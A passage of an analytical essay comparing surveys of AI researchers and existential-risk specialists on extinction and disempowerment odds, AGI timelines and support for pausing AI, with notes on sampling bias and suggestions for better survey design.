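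This figure differs from a p(doom) because the question covered every cause, not only AI, and people understood "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not consider it disempowerment if AIs were in charge but human preferences still had a major influence.

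Other groups have given much lower figures when asked similar questions. Grace and colleagues asked the AI researchers they surveyed about extremely bad outcomes. They also describe a 2022 study that included 15 existential-risk specialists and 88 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
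| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | an extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction, if machines come to do every task better than people | 5% |
| 15 existential-risk specialists, 2022 | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causing human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The summit's leaders gave a figure five times as high as the one existential-risk specialists gave in 2022. Part of the gap must come from the summit's question, which also covered disempowerment and other causes. Four years of rapid AI progress and the choice of respondents may explain some of the rest, but separating these effects would require asking the same people the same question twice.

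Attendees also gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of existing, and the median answer was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. This definition includes a lot of physical work, and one attendee would have answered one to three years earlier if it had covered only jobs done on a computer.

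People who expected AGI sooner tended to think the danger was greater, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there may be no link. Either way, a person's timeline is a poor guide to how dangerous they think AI is, as the contrast between Amodei and Kokotajlo suggests.

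None of the published questions was about whether AI should slow down. The closest was about which fields most needed more resources, and attendees put advocacy and policy near the top. Only 15% included technical safety research in their three choices. One attendee commented that a slowdown or pause should have been its own category and deserved much more support.

Critics objected to calling the attendees the field's leaders. One said the organisers had mostly invited people from a single intellectual cluster, centred on effective altruism and a few shared offices, that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. The critic added that attendees had received memos in which prominent members of the cluster urged more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans. The 43 of the 59 who then asked for more resources for that problem might have been repeating what they had just read.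 An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that other attendees had voted the popular ones to the top.

Another commenter listed groups the summit might have missed, including people close to MIRI, PauseAI, Anthropic and academic machine learning. One attendee thought about half of these groups were reasonably well represented. It is hard to say which way this biases the median, since more people from MIRI would raise it and more academics would probably lower it. McLean's interviews also lacked people from MIRI.

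### Companies and universities

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2025: seven at the leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics and five others. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path to AI that could do AI research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance.

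Every interviewee from the leading companies said that they regularly discussed AI improving itself and that their employers encouraged this. Some academics had hardly considered it. One interviewee said that a scientist who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched models improve for years and seen one objection after another fail. Academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI and worked in a culture that rewards criticism. Sceptics said that firm believers in AGI are more likely to join the companies, and that the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what they can do.

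Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, and rapid progress since the interviews has supported their predictions about coding. But they may be wrong about how much AI research will speed up, because that depends on more than code. Their expectations also do not show whether they want to slow down. The interviewees were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. One company researcher thought verification would be "a nightmare", and several sceptics preferred mandatory reporting.

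The numbers are too small to measure how wide the divide is. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues also deliberately looked for people who disagreed with each other. This is a good way to collect arguments, but it doesn't reliably show how common each opinion is.

### What other AI researchers worry about

Two much larger surveys seem to conflict on whether AI researchers fear extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) reported that only 3% of respondents worried most about existential risk. Grace and colleagues found that 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

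The London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and used 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. The most common answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks overall.

In Grace and colleagues' survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A person can name misinformation as their main worry and still put the chance of extinction at 10%, because misinformation is already happening.

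The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%) separately from existential risk. One person whose answer went under "safety" had written that AGI was approaching and "we are not ready". Adding these categories to existential risk gives at most 12%, since some answers belonged to more than one. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete.

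Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 authors from six leading AI publications and conferences, and 2,778 took part. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He argued that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. If many sceptics also declined, the results would exaggerate researchers' fears.

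AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to think this effect was small. The group, which ran the survey, paid participants and did not mention risk in the invitation. About 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with about 4% in London. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

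That addresses who answered, but not Dietterich's complaint about the question. People who have barely considered extinction may write 5% because someone asked them for a number. Grace and colleagues' own results show how much wording can matter. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

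These surveys are better evidence that many AI researchers have mixed feelings. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them, about a third of the whole sample, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

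Field's respondents were similarly hard to classify. While 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to worry more, so Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments for it. But people who already worry have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed participants' opinions.

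All these researchers answered before the AI agents of 2026 existed. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026.

### Which results are solid

A small sample can show that a combination of views exists, even if it cannot show how common it is. To judge how common a view is, one has to consider how differently its supporters and opponents might respond to an invitation. Let *s* be the share of respondents who hold a view, and suppose that people who hold it are *k* times as likely to respond as people who do not. The true share is then

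*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

About 60% of respondents to AE Studio's survey supported a pause or dramatic slowdown. If supporters were only one and a half times as likely to respond as other researchers, the true share would be 50%. It is therefore plausible that most alignment researchers wanted a pause or dramatic slowdown in 2024, but a modest response bias could have produced this majority, especially as AE Studio recruited on forums where people often argue for such measures.

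Opposition to speeding up AI is a better-supported finding. Only two of the 39 voters on the Effective Altruism Forum favoured it. Even if supporters of speeding up AI were a fifth as likely to vote as everyone else, their true share would be about 21%. None of Field's eight safety researchers wanted AGI as fast as possible. But both groups have close ties to effective altruism or organised safety research, and people like Mechanize's founders might take part in neither.

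It is less certain that few researchers think AGI should never be built. Five of the 39 voters held this view, and if people who hold it were also only a fifth as likely to vote as others, their true share would be about 42%. That assumption is extreme, but people who want a permanent ban do have reasons to avoid forums and fellowships with links to AI companies.

### What a better survey would ask

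Marta and Tom would give identical answers to most of these surveys. Survey designers could tell them apart by asking whether they would support a ten-year pause if every leading developer had to obey it, whether they would still support it if only American companies had to, and how likely they think it is that everyone would obey.

People who support a pause should also say what would end it, because someone who wants 16 months of tests and someone who wants to wait for smarter humans could both agree with AE Studio's statement. Questions about risk should separate extinction from disempowerment and specify whether respondents should assume that governments intervene.

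*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, recommends asking researchers at the leading companies when they would act on their concerns. Its author hopes the answers would prepare the way for a conditional pledge to slow capabilities research, even at some personal sacrifice. Such a survey could distinguish researchers who would stop work if half their colleagues did from those who would never stop, though both may have signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

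Surveys need a representative sample as well as better questions. Pollsters could start by listing everyone who has recently published research on existential risk, received a grant for it or held a safety job at an AI company. If the list had 1,000 names, they would need answers from about 280 randomly chosen people to estimate the share who hold a given view to within five percentage points. At AI Impacts' response rate, they would get only 150 answers even if they contacted everyone on the list. They could then telephone a few dozen randomly chosen people who had not replied to find out whether their views were different.
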